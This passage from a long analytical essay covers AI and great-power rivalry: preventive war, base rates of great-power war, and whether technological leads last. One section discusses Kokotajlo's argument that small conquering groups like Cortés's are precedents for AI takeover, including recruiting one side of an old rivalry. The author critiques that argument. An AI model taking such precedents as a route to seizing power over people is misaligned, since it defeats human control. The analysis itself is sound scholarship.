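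If deterrence by sabotage worked, it would favour a world in which several rival governments each controlled AI on their own territory. A national project to dominate the world would be an obvious target for sabotage, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American one. Private firms would struggle to stay independent, because Beijing would treat an alarming project at an American company as an American threat, and Washington would want to know about the project before Beijing did. Inspections might later develop into international control, but the threat of attack would come from states.

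### Nuclear deterrence and evidence from wargames

A state that could still destroy its rival after losing the AI race would have much less reason to fight a preventive war. The risk of such a war therefore depends heavily on whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues think it might, by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by making an impenetrable missile defence. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argued in 2025 that countermeasures could defeat these methods and would be hard even for superintelligence to overcome.

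The size of China's nuclear arsenal supports Fearon's argument. China has around 600 warheads, and an attack that destroyed 99 per cent of them would leave six, enough to devastate several American cities. An American president would need extraordinary confidence in an untested system to order such an attack. In the model, the declining state could therefore still protect what it valued most, even if it lost influence over trade or smaller countries.

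Rendall and colleagues answer that even mistaken fear can be dangerous. A government that wrongly believed its missiles were vulnerable might use them too soon in a crisis. Fearon also doubts whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence, and they object that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely.

Wargames offer some evidence on how people respond to this kind of fear. Jacquelyn Schneider reviews the findings in *The Geopolitics of AI* (2026), a collection edited by Hal Brands. She concludes, as quoted in Alnajar's review of the book, that fear is "far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence". *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), an earlier study by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, put 580 players through a crisis between two nuclear powers. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system might be open to cyberattack,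 and some received a secret way into the enemy's. Players who feared for their own systems showed no immediate urge to use nuclear weapons first. The larger danger came from players who trusted their secret access and attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

These results count against the idea that a frightened state will automatically strike. But pre-emption means attacking because the enemy seems about to attack, while a preventive war can begin when no attack is expected for years. Players in a game also risk far less than states at war. The finding about overconfidence may be more useful for AI, because a government with a new and powerful system could easily overestimate it. That would make the leading state more dangerous than the theory of preventive war suggests.

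It also complicates Brands's claim in the same book that American advantage is the foundation of stability in the age of AGI. That advantage might discourage attacks once it was secure, but while it was still growing it would give a rival a reason to act early and might make Washington overconfident.

### Xi Jinping and the trap

The Thucydides Trap has become part of diplomacy between Washington and Beijing. When President Trump visited Beijing on 14 May 2026, Xi Jinping asked whether the two countries could overcome it, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Xi also proposed a relationship of "constructive strategic stability" and warned that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict. At the White House on 24 September, he said "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome," as quoted in The Tribune's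 *China and US must hold line of no conflict, no confrontation* (2026). He also spoke that day of keeping AI under human control.

Xi had used the phrase "Thucydides Trap" for years. In a 2014 Huffington Post interview, he said that everyone should work together to avoid it. Allison welcomed the remarks in May. He told the broadcaster CNA that Xi and Trump both wanted to keep their rivalry from becoming a war, and called their agreement on strategic stability a step in the right direction (*Xi's 'Thucydides' Trap' warning during summit with Trump revives debate*).

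The phrase also serves Chinese interests. An essay from the Lowy Institute (2026), an Australian think tank, argues that it presents China as the responsible party and implies that the United States will be to blame if it keeps treating China as an adversary. The phrase also reduces American policy to a choice between cooperation and confrontation, although the disputes over trade and semiconductors allow many mixtures of the two. The Irish Times column *A conflict between the US and China now looks inevitable*, published during the May summit, drew a gloomier lesson from the same idea, using Allison's sixteen cases to argue that conflict was likely.

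The analogy has shaped how leaders describe the rivalry and what they ask of each other, though there is little evidence so far that it has changed what either government builds or deploys. Fear of the trap may make leaders take more care to avoid a war, but those who believe a war is coming anyway have a reason to fight while they are still stronger.

In September Xi also called for regular talks between the two armed forces and better ways of handling crises. Such measures can prevent a war from starting by accident or misunderstanding. They do less to solve the problem that Fearon and Powell identified, because neither government can use a speech or a hotline to bind successors who have a decisive advantage in AI.

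## How often great powers fight

Allison's team counted wars among rivalries that it already considered dangerous. A forecaster can also count how often great powers have fought throughout recorded history. This gives a base rate, which is the frequency of an outcome in a set of comparable past cases, called a reference class. The base rate of great-power war matters for AI governance because a war between the United States and China could destroy chip factories and end any cooperation on AI safety.

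### Counting the wars

For the earlier centuries, many scholars rely on data from the political scientist Jack Levy. His *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815* (1994) records wars in which the participants lost at least 1,000 people in total. In a later survey, *War and Peace* (2002), he defines a great-power war as one with at least one great power on each side, so Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine doesn't count. Levy finds that great-power wars averaged about one per decade over five centuries but became much rarer over that time, with only three in the twentieth century.

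*The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward, 2002) lists ten wars since 1816 with major powers on both sides. It uses data from the Correlates of War project, which covers wars between states since 1816 that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. The project leaves out civilian deaths because the records are too poor. Its list of states for the early nineteenth century has only twenty-odd members, nearly all of them European.

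The Korean War, the last of the ten, is the hardest to classify. Chinese and American troops fought each other there from 1950 to 1953. The Correlates of War project counts it because the project treats China as a major power from the Communist victory in 1949, but Levy's three wars do not include it. China was poor and had no nuclear weapons, yet its army drove the Americans back from the Chinese border and held them to a stalemate. Calling China a great power because of that result is circular, since it uses the war's outcome to decide whether the war counts. But leaving China out makes the peace look longer. Siverson and Ward criticise the political scientist J. David Singer for limiting the peace to the superpowers and their European allies, although he had earlier argued that such a division made no sense after 1920.

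### Could the peace be luck?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the peace among great powers since 1945, often called the Long Peace, reflects a real decline in war. Using the years from 1495 to 1945 as a baseline, he put the chance of 65 years with only one great-power war at one in a thousand. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller put the chance of 70 peaceful years at 24.3 per cent. When an 80,000 Hours listener asked why the estimates differed so much if both used Levy's data, Braumoeller answered that they counted different kinds of war. His was for "systemic" wars, which involve most of the great powers, such as the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars.

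A simple model shows how much this choice matters. If wars come at random, with the same chance every year and an average gap of T years, the probability of t years without one is

P = e^(−t/T)

Braumoeller puts the average gap between systemic wars at about 50 years. The last one ended 81 years ago. If such wars start at random at a constant average rate, the chance of going 81 years without one is e^(−81/50), or about 20%. The Correlates of War list has nine major-power wars between 1816 and 1945, or one every 14.4 years, and the last war on the list ended in 1953.

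| Kind of war | Average gap in years | Years since the last one | Chance of so long a gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systemic wars | 50 | 81 | 0.20 |
| Major-power wars, at the 1816–1945 rate | 14.4 | 73 | 0.006 |
| Great-power wars, at Levy's average rate, leaving out Korea | 10 | 81 | 0.0003 |

A gap as long as the present one would occur about one time in five even if the risk of a systemic war had never changed, which is too often to rule out luck. This does not mean there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is unchanged. A lower risk would make a long gap more likely, so the peace is still some evidence that the risk has fallen.

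The other two results are weaker evidence of a change than they look, because they assume that wars arrive independently and at a steady rate. Great-power wars were already becoming rarer long before 1945, so Levy's five-century average overstates the rate that people in 1945 should have expected. Wars also come in clusters, which makes long gaps more common than the formula implies. Four of the nine wars between 1816 and 1945 fell between 1853 and 1871, and three began in 1938 or 1939.

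The number of great powers also affects how surprising a long peace is. Siverson and Ward count an average of about 20 pairs of major powers a year between 1871 and 1913, and 12 between 1947 and 2000. Each period had one disputed or distant war, the Russo-Japanese War in the first and the Korean War in the second. The earlier peace was more surprising because more pairs could have fought, and it ended in the First World War.

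### Clauset's simulated histories

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested whether large wars between any states have become rarer. He drew on the proposal by the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson that wars begin at random and that their sizes follow a power law. Under a power law, the probability that a war kills x people is proportional to x^(−α). Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, puts α at 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, so about three in ten wars that reach a given size become at least ten times as deadly.

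Clauset illustrates how strange this is by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with today's average. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in a line could see only short people for a long time and wrongly conclude that giants no longer existed.

His data cover 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003, with a new one every 1.91 years on average. He defined a large war as one in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began up to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could produce such a lull, he kept the date of each war but gave it a size drawn at random from the historical sizes, and repeated this many times. Of these simulated histories, 62 per cent contained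 a 64-year period at least as peaceful as the one from 1940 to 2003.

Clauset then extended the simulation into the future. The post-war pattern would have to last about 100 years after 2003 before it became statistically distinguishable from luck. Even with no large wars, it would become distinguishable only a few decades sooner. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that a model including who fought, where and why might shorten it.

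These results do not show that the risk has stayed the same, because with so few large wars the test could easily miss a moderate decline. Clauset says only that any change cannot have been dramatic. He also measured the size of wars by the absolute number of deaths. World population has grown about eightfold since the early nineteenth century, so a constant number of deaths would mean a much smaller risk for each person. Clauset objects that dividing by population assumes that wars grow in proportion to it, and he sees little evidence that they do.

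### Braumoeller and the reply from Pinker's side

Braumoeller studied how readily states start fighting separately from how readily a fight grows. To measure the first, he counted the times one state used force and the other answered with force, then divided by the number of pairs of states able to reach each other and so have an opportunity to fight. He chose to count only answered uses of force after Pinker objected that an earlier measure included incidents with no real chance of becoming wars. He then used a computer to look for years when the rate changed by more than chance would explain.

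The median rate of conflict initiation, excluding the world wars, quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War and then fell by more than half, according to a passage from Braumoeller's book quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019). The early figures come mostly from Europe during an unusually peaceful period, so the rise may be partly an artefact of the data. When Braumoeller added colonial wars and wars between non-state groups, he found no change in the total number over 200 years. He also found no trend in how far wars escalate, although better battlefield medicine should have reduced deaths.

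One good reply from Pinker's side is that much of this evidence comes from wars the Long Peace was never meant to cover. In *Comments on Taleb*, Pinker explains that the Long Peace concerns only wars among great powers and developed states. Clauset's data include the war between Iran and Iraq, but that war is weak evidence about whether the United States will fight China.

The other reply is that different tests do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the sizes of all the wars, not just the largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely date for a fall in deadliness. Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that the fall could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, used a method designed for data with extreme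 values and found changes around 1910 and 1950. This is reasonable evidence of a change in the middle of the century. But a change in the typical war is weaker evidence about the rare, enormous wars that most concern a forecaster.

People have also announced the decline of war too early. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, reprints a passage by a nineteenth-century writer who claimed that wars were clearly becoming less frequent and cited nearly forty years of peace as proof. The writer made this claim just after the Crimean War had ended that peace.

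### Why size matters as much as frequency

Levy finds that great-power wars became less frequent over five centuries but more severe. If such wars became half as common but ten times as deadly, the expected number of deaths would rise fivefold. Clauset's model gives a 43 per cent chance that a century will include at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, which had 16.6 million in his data. A nuclear war could kill far more people, most of them civilians, and these datasets don't count civilian deaths.

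In a passage quoted in the *Hemoclysm Working Paper*, Pinker agrees that a war could kill 100 million people, calling it extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely". The dispute is mostly about how small the risk is. Nobody can learn much about the upper limit on war deaths from past wars, because the power law, if extended far enough, predicts more deaths than there are people.

### What has kept the peace, and what AI might do to it

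Nuclear weapons are the most plausible explanation for peace between Washington and Moscow. They may also stop small wars from growing, as in the 1999 war between India and Pakistan. AI could strengthen deterrence by helping governments recognise false alarms, or weaken it by making leaders fear, rightly or wrongly, that their missiles are vulnerable. During an AI race, fear seems more likely to dominate, because neither side would know what the other's systems could do.

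The evidence that trade prevents war is weaker. War between trading partners costs both of them business, but trade was also at a historic high just before the First World War. Levy notes that Britain's economic ties with Germany were one reason it avoided a firm promise to fight beside France and Russia, a promise that might have deterred Berlin. In 2024 *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* re-examined a study that had linked wider trade ties to fewer armed disputes, and found no such link for actual wars. For now, AI gives great powers a shared interest in the chip factories that a war over Taiwan would endanger. In the longer run, AI would probably weaken trade's restraint on war if automated factories let countries make at home what they now import.

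American dominance helps explain why Japan, Germany, France and Britain have not fought one another, since all became American allies. It explains less about the Soviet Union, which was never under American protection. Lynch, in *Historical Insights Into Great Power Competition*, expects China and Russia to keep building alternatives to American-led institutions, dividing much of the world into blocs. A secure American lead in AI would strengthen the peace that rests on American dominance, while a Chinese lead would weaken it. The shift in power toward either lead could itself provoke a preventive war.

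Many people now regard wars of conquest as wrong, and democracies almost never fight each other. Levy knows of no stronger regularity in the study of war. But peace among democracies can't explain peace with the Soviet Union or China, and popular opposition to war is not a reliable safeguard. Braumoeller told 80,000 Hours that the movement to abolish war was at its height between the world wars. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) uses the frequency of the word "anti-war" in books to help date the change in battle deaths. This assumes that the two move together, which the 1930s give reason to doubt. AI would probably weaken the restraint that public opinion provides, since a leader who can send machines instead of soldiers has fewer grieving families to answer to.

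Some of the peace was luck. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. AI could leave an officer in Petrov's position less time to decide, or lead a government to replace the officer with an automated system.

### A rough prior

A forecaster can turn this into a prior, a starting probability to adjust with further evidence. Suppose the average gap between systemic wars is either still 50 years or has grown to 200, and that both seemed equally likely in 1945. The probability of going the 81 years since then without a systemic war was about 0.20 if the average gap is 50 years and 0.67 if it is 200, so the forecaster should now give the 200-year gap a probability of about 77 per cent. Weighting the two accordingly gives about an 8 per cent chance of a systemic war in the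 next ten years, and about 32 per cent in the next fifty. The chance of a more limited war between great powers, like the one in Korea, must be higher.

The 200-year gap is only an illustration, and the estimate also depends on the starting probabilities. Someone who began 80 per cent confident that nothing had changed would put the risk for the next decade at 12 per cent, while someone who began 20 per cent confident would put it at 6 per cent. If AI doubled the risk on both views, the original estimate of 8 per cent would rise to about 15 per cent. A forecaster's judgement about AI can therefore affect the estimate as much as their position on the Long Peace.

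## Whether the first state to gain a technology keeps the lead

A country has most to fear from a rival's AI if the rival can stay ahead. A lasting benefit from being the first to have a technology is called a first-mover advantage. In the model of preventive war, even a small shift in power can be worth fighting over if the winner keeps the prize permanently. Some technological leads have lasted for generations, while others disappeared within five years.

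Inventing a technology, adopting it widely and using it to rule other people are separate achievements, and a different country may accomplish each one. Chinese alchemists had discovered gunpowder by the ninth century. European armies later used guns most effectively, and in the sixteenth century guns helped Spain conquer two American empires. A forecaster who expects the first country with transformative AI to dominate the world assumes that one country will do all three.

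Brands (2025) writes in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China* that the country that leads in an era's key technologies tends to set that era's rules. But a country can lead either by inventing those technologies or by using them better than anyone else.

### Invention and adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that wide adoption has mattered more than invention. He rejects the "leading-sector" account, in which a breakthrough creates a fast-growing industry, one country dominates it, and near-monopoly profits lift that country above its rivals. A government that believes this account will try to reach the next breakthrough first and keep it from leaking abroad.

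Ding starts instead from general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Their largest benefits come decades after the invention, once ordinary firms have rebuilt their workshops and learned what the new machines are good for. The country whose firms adapt fastest gains the most. Ding thinks that country's main asset is "skill infrastructure", meaning education and training that produce a broad base of competent engineers as well as a few brilliant scientists. He tests the two accounts on three industrial revolutions.

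| Industrial revolution | Leading-sector account | Ding's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, from the late 18th century | Britain leads through cotton textiles | Britain leads because machinery spreads through many industries |
| Second, from the late 19th century | Germany leads through chemicals | The United States leads through machine tools and interchangeable parts |
| Third, from the late 20th century | Japan leads through consumer electronics | The United States leads because computers spread through the whole economy |

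Both accounts predict that Britain would lead, so Ding relies on timing and breadth to decide between them. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he says that cotton attracts attention because it grew so fast, but that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands because iron machinery slowly spread through its whole economy. Mechanics' institutes helped this spread by holding evening lectures. Economic historians now date the main acceleration of British growth to the nineteenth century, decades after the cotton boom began, which fits Ding's account better.

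The German case is a better test because the two accounts imply different winners. German firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes before 1914, yet the United States took the lead in productivity. American manufacturers had spread machine tools from gunmaking to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. But the United States also had a huge home market and cheap raw materials, which would have favoured mass production whatever its engineers knew.

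Japan was predicted to overtake the United States but never did. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, disagree about how much this proves. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen think it strongly supports Ding's argument, because Japan dominated several new industries and still fell short. David Kang thinks Japan was simply too small. He suggests that it would have needed three times the American income per person to match the whole American economy, but he puts the American population in the 1990s at 350 million. It was about 250 million in 1990, so Japan would have needed only twice the American income per person.

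Ding answers that Japan's challenge was real. In the early 1990s its income per person reached about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output 71 per cent. But Japan could have overtaken the United States in productivity, the measure Ding uses, and still remained a much smaller power. The case is therefore better evidence about why productivity rises than about which state leads the world.

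Britain's lead in one industrial era did not keep it ahead in the next. Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent (2024), in *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm*, cite an index of industrialisation on which Britain scored 87 in 1880, the United States 38 and Germany 25. By 1913, both rivals had overtaken Britain in total manufacturing. Mazarr and colleagues think great powers usually fail to adapt when the sources of strength change, and count imperial Spain, the Ottoman Empire and the Soviet Union among the failures. CSET compares a widespread innovation to a change in the natural environment, after which traits that once held a state back can become useful.

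Daniel Drezner's main objection to Ding's theory is that we recognise general-purpose technologies only in hindsight. Ding points to work by Sergio Petralia, who looks for patents that use the vocabulary of a technology and counts how many technical fields they come from. Drezner also thinks the theory includes too little politics, since spreading a technology creates losers who may resist it. Wei and Solingen give the example of American efforts to block renewable energy.

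Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China in AI because it has more people able to apply the technology throughout the economy. He thinks Washington worries too much about breakthroughs leaking to China and too little about training and attracting engineers. Kang gives more weight to China's size, since with four times the population it needs only a quarter of American income per person to have an equal economy. Ding replies that China's output is around 65 per cent of America's, which leaves it further behind the United States than Japan was at its peak.

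Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might drive its own spread by replacing workers, which is a harder question for Ding. A factory that wanted electric motors in 1900 had to find people who understood them, but a firm that wants to use AI can increasingly ask the AI to write the software, redesign the work and teach the staff. If that continues, a broad base of engineers will be a smaller advantage than it was with electricity, and adoption will depend more on computing capacity, power supply and whether laws and managers allow it. Adoption would also be faster than in Ding's cases, where it took decades.

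### Why some weapons spread quickly

Military innovations spread at very different speeds. Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains this by how much money an innovation costs and how far a force has to reorganise to use it. Rich states quickly copy innovations that mainly require money, but even they may fail to copy those that require reorganisation, because officers have careers and habits tied to the old way of fighting. States that can't copy an innovation may respond in other ways, such as allying with a state that has it.

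Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918, but by 1941 Japan and the United States were ahead of Britain in using carriers together to attack other fleets. Suicide bombing costs very little, but Horowitz expects older armed groups to resist it because their routines are harder to change. In an H-Diplo/ISSF exchange, critics objected that a group's size would be a better measure of its flexibility than its age.

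The barriers to training an AI model differ from the barriers to using one. Training a leading model costs a great deal, so few states will do it. Downloading a published model costs almost nothing, but an army that wants to use it to fight differently has to change its training, chain of command and rules about who may order an attack. Many armies will therefore probably have AI before many use it well. The first army to reorganise successfully could gain more than the country that trained the first model.

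### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 AI Impacts essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* argues from three conquests that a small group can take over a much larger society without starting with more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers by Kokotajlo's count.

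Kokotajlo attributes the Spanish advantage over the Aztecs to better technology and experience in diplomacy and war, and thinks that AI could have a larger advantage over people. He wrote that he was not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading some history books had not changed his overall opinion.

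One objection is that these conquests owed much to disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed its ruler along with a large part of the population. An epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca emperor too, and his sons had just fought a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help Afonso. That is true, but Afonso conquered no empire, and his case, the only one without an epidemic, involved by far the smallest conquest.

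Another objection is that local people did most of the fighting. Kokotajlo puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98 per cent. Many of these soldiers came from Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the Aztecs, and saw the war as their own. He sees this as part of the danger, since a newcomer who can recruit one side of an old quarrel doesn't need a large army. He has a point, because the allies helped win the war and Spain ended up ruling Mexico. A state with advanced AI could offer its systems to one of two rival governments in a region and gain influence over both.

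Afonso's success was also less complete than Kokotajlo suggests. He dates the completion of Afonso's plan to 1513, but in that year Afonso failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea. Muslim merchants kept carrying spices through the Red Sea to Egypt, and by mid-century this trade had largely recovered. The Portuguese taxed shipping and held fortified harbours, but ruled little territory inland. They lost to Chinese fleets in 1521 and 1522.

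Kokotajlo also chose three successful conquests. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. They had similar weapons to the successful conquerors and the same experience of the Americas, but only four of them survived. The conquests show that a modest lead can sometimes bring down an empire, but we can't use them to estimate how often it will.

### The Dreadnought and the atomic bomb

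Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. With ten heavy guns of the same size and steam turbines, it could outfight and outrun any older battleship, including all of Britain's. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, historian Niall Ferguson and Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen use it as a warning in an October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, available in Chinese translation as Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026). They write that the ship wiped out a century of accumulated advantage almost overnight and gave Germany a chance to catch up.

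This overstates what Britain lost. It had about two battleships for every German one in 1906, and roughly three modern battleships and battlecruisers for every two German ones in 1914. Britain stayed ahead, though by less, because it had more shipyards and paid to use them. Holding back would not have preserved the value of its old fleet, since Japan and the United States were already planning similar ships. The *Dreadnought* therefore gives some support to both sides in the AI debate. An innovation can destroy the value of what the leader already owns, but a leader with the larger industry can still get ahead in the new technology.

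The American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from July 1945 to August 1949, is a clearer case of a lead that didn't bring control. In those years Communists took power in Czechoslovakia, Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost eleven months, and Communist armies won most of China. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade as a warning, although those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Fear of the bomb may have been one reason Soviet fighters did not attack the planes supplying Berlin, but it did not make Stalin give up eastern Europe.

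The American nuclear monopoly also ended sooner than the CIA expected. In July 1949 the agency thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested their first one in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Moscow the American plutonium bomb design, and the Soviets copied it for their first bomb.

AI may well be more useful for domination than the atomic bomb was. A bomb can destroy a city but can't help a state govern it, and the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948. AI could help a state read intercepted messages, run an occupied country and design better weapons, all without killing the people it wanted to control. But a leader in AI would face rivals with nuclear weapons and working governments, while the conquistadors faced enemies weakened by epidemics and civil war. In that respect, the leader's position would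 be more like that of the United States in 1945 than that of the conquistadors in 1519.

### When a lead grows

Past leads usually shrank because other countries copied the leader. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, asks when an AI lead would grow instead. It treats a first mover's head start as temporary and looks for conditions under which it feeds on itself. Suppose x is the leader's edge in the quality of its AI and z is its edge in how widely it uses AI. If chips are plentiful, a simplified version of the model is:

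change in x per year = −ax + bz

change in z per year = cx − dz

The leading country has two advantages, better AI and wider use of it, and a and d measure how quickly these fade as the rival copies and catches up. b measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and c measures how much improving the AI increases its use. When a and d are both positive, the lead grows if b × c is larger than a × d.

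In one of Sytsma's examples, both edges fade at 25 per cent a year and feedback is weak, with b at 0.05 and c at 0.1. The lead disappears because b × c is 0.005, which is less than a × d, at 0.0625. In another example, the edges fade at 20 per cent a year, but b and c are both 0.9. Here b × c is 0.81 and a × d is only 0.04, so the lead grows even though AI never speeds up its own research. If AI did speed up its own research enough, a would turn negative and the edge in quality would grow without help from wider use. The full model adds limits on hardware, which a rich leader can overcome by building more data centres.

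Sytsma ran the full model thousands of times with different numbers, giving the leader a head start of between three months and two years. Only 20 to 24 per cent of the runs produced the kind of lead that fades, depending on the head start and how fast investment responded. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader's income grew to a hundred times its rival's within 20 years, which requires growing about 26 percentage points a year faster than the rival.

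These figures depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose and are not forecasts. Nobody has measured b or c for advanced AI, so the simulations draw each evenly from between 0 and 1. If both edges fade at 22 per cent a year, that range alone makes b × c exceed a × d in about 80 per cent of draws. If b and c could not realistically exceed 0.2, leads would always fade in this simple version of the model. The model is more useful for deciding what to measure, especially how much companies improve their AI by having customers use it.

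Sytsma also finds that a follower can do much more about a gap while it is small. This finding could be dangerous, because a government that believed it would have a reason to sabotage its rival early. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Belief in a first-mover advantage can therefore affect who controls AI even if the belief is wrong.

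### Advantage or commodity

Mark Leonard, a contributor to *The Geopolitics of AI*, does not accept Brands's view that stability will rest on American advantage. He expects that "AI will get commodified, erasing any first-mover advantage". Commodities, such as wheat or steel, are sold in much the same form by many suppliers. If Leonard is right, no country can rely for long on better AI as the basis for an international order, and the more important contest will be over the ideas about human beings that governments and companies build into their digital systems.

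Alnajar points out that Brands's concluding chapter says first movers are eventually overtaken, but applies this to America's rivals and not to America. Brands could answer that a country can stay ahead by repeatedly moving first, as Britain did for a time with battleships. Washington would then have to keep renewing its advantage, and failing to do so even once could endanger the order that depends on it.

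Much of the disagreement is about how hard it is to copy a breakthrough. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts people who expect rivals to imitate quickly with those who expect catching up to become slower and more expensive. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither the United States nor China is likely to gain a lead large enough for hegemony, because that would require a breakthrough the leader could defend. It adds that even many researchers who expect fast progress have become more sceptical of a sudden takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that no one can catch up.

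Another RAND study, on how AGI could affect the rise and fall of nations, sets out eight scenarios and gives most weight to how centralised AGI development is. geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises three of them. In "The New '90s", centralised development leaves the United States far ahead, much as it was after the Cold War. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads several countries to stop developing AGI. A centralised Chinese project could also give China the kind of lead that the United States has in "The New '90s".

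*Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power over other countries as AGI develops. The losses deserve attention because a country could build the best AI and still weaken itself, for example by frightening its allies or by putting so many people out of work that its politics broke down.

### Can an AI empire pay its way?

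Schmidt, Ferguson and Klaassen think the outcome may depend on who can afford to compete, rather than on who reaches AGI first. They describe the United States and China as building "AI empires" that other countries depend on for models, chips and computing services they can't inspect or replace. Software was cheap to copy for about forty years, but they think AI has made scarcity important again because the best models need huge amounts of energy, minerals, chips and money.

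China and the United States have opposite weaknesses, since China lacks the most advanced chips and the United States has an ageing electricity grid. Both also face what the essay calls a trilemma, in which a great power can afford any two of technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare, but hardly all three. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914 while introducing old-age pensions. By 1945 its public debt was about 249 per cent of GDP, and it gave up much of its empire as it built a welfare state. The United States spent about $881 billion on interest on its debt in 2024, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defence.

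The British example is weaker than it looks. Before 1914 Britain paid for both battleships and pensions, partly by taxing the rich more heavily. Two world wars caused most of the later debt, and colonial peoples' demands for independence would have made the empire expensive to keep anyway. The essay also acknowledges that empires can fail because their institutions stop working, as Qing China's did in the nineteenth century.

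AI could make the essay's three goals easier or harder to afford. If it makes the economy grow much faster, tax revenue could cover all three. If it puts people out of work before it raises revenue, welfare will cost more just when the race is most expensive. Companies pay for most of the American AI build-out, so it competes with pensions for public money only if the government takes over the bill or has to rescue the companies. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* expects the build-out of 2025 to 2028 to cost more than the Apollo programme, the Manhattan Project, the Marshall Plan, rural electrification and the interstate highways combined, which together cost roughly $1.2 trillion in today's money. Ferguson has argued elsewhere that the only limits on the race today are financial and physical, so a fall in investors' confidence could slow it sooner than any treaty.

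### The gap at the end of 2026

The best evidence for Leonard's argument is the spread of downloadable, open-weight models, which CIGI notes come mainly from Chinese laboratories. Researchers in Montreal have further trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on 20 African languages, and its users don't need a giant data centre. On 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best open-weight models are some months behind the best that American companies sell. This gap is far shorter than the four years of the nuclear monopoly, and a model a few months old is good enough for most uses.

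Brands's side can reply that the public gap understates the real one, because the leading companies have stronger, unreleased models. The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months. A rival six months behind can then handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's. If progress speeds up until the doubling time is two months, the same six-month delay means the rival can handle tasks only an eighth as long.

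A few measurements over the next few years would help settle the dispute. Leonard's position would be stronger if open-weight models stayed within months of the leaders while progress accelerated, if customers switched easily between suppliers, and if prices fell towards the cost of electricity and chips. Brands's would be stronger if open-weight models fell further behind, particularly after Chinese developers lost access to rented American chips, or if the companies with the most users improved fastest because of what they learned from those users. On Ding's account, it would also help to count how many ordinary firms have changed the way they work, because widespread adoption could put a country with slightly worse models ahead.

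None of these measurements would show that a leading state could rule others, because that would also depend on whether its rivals could still retaliate. The present American lead belongs to companies, so the US government can turn it into power over other countries only if those companies cooperate or the government takes control of what they have built.

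## When governments take control of a technology from its makers

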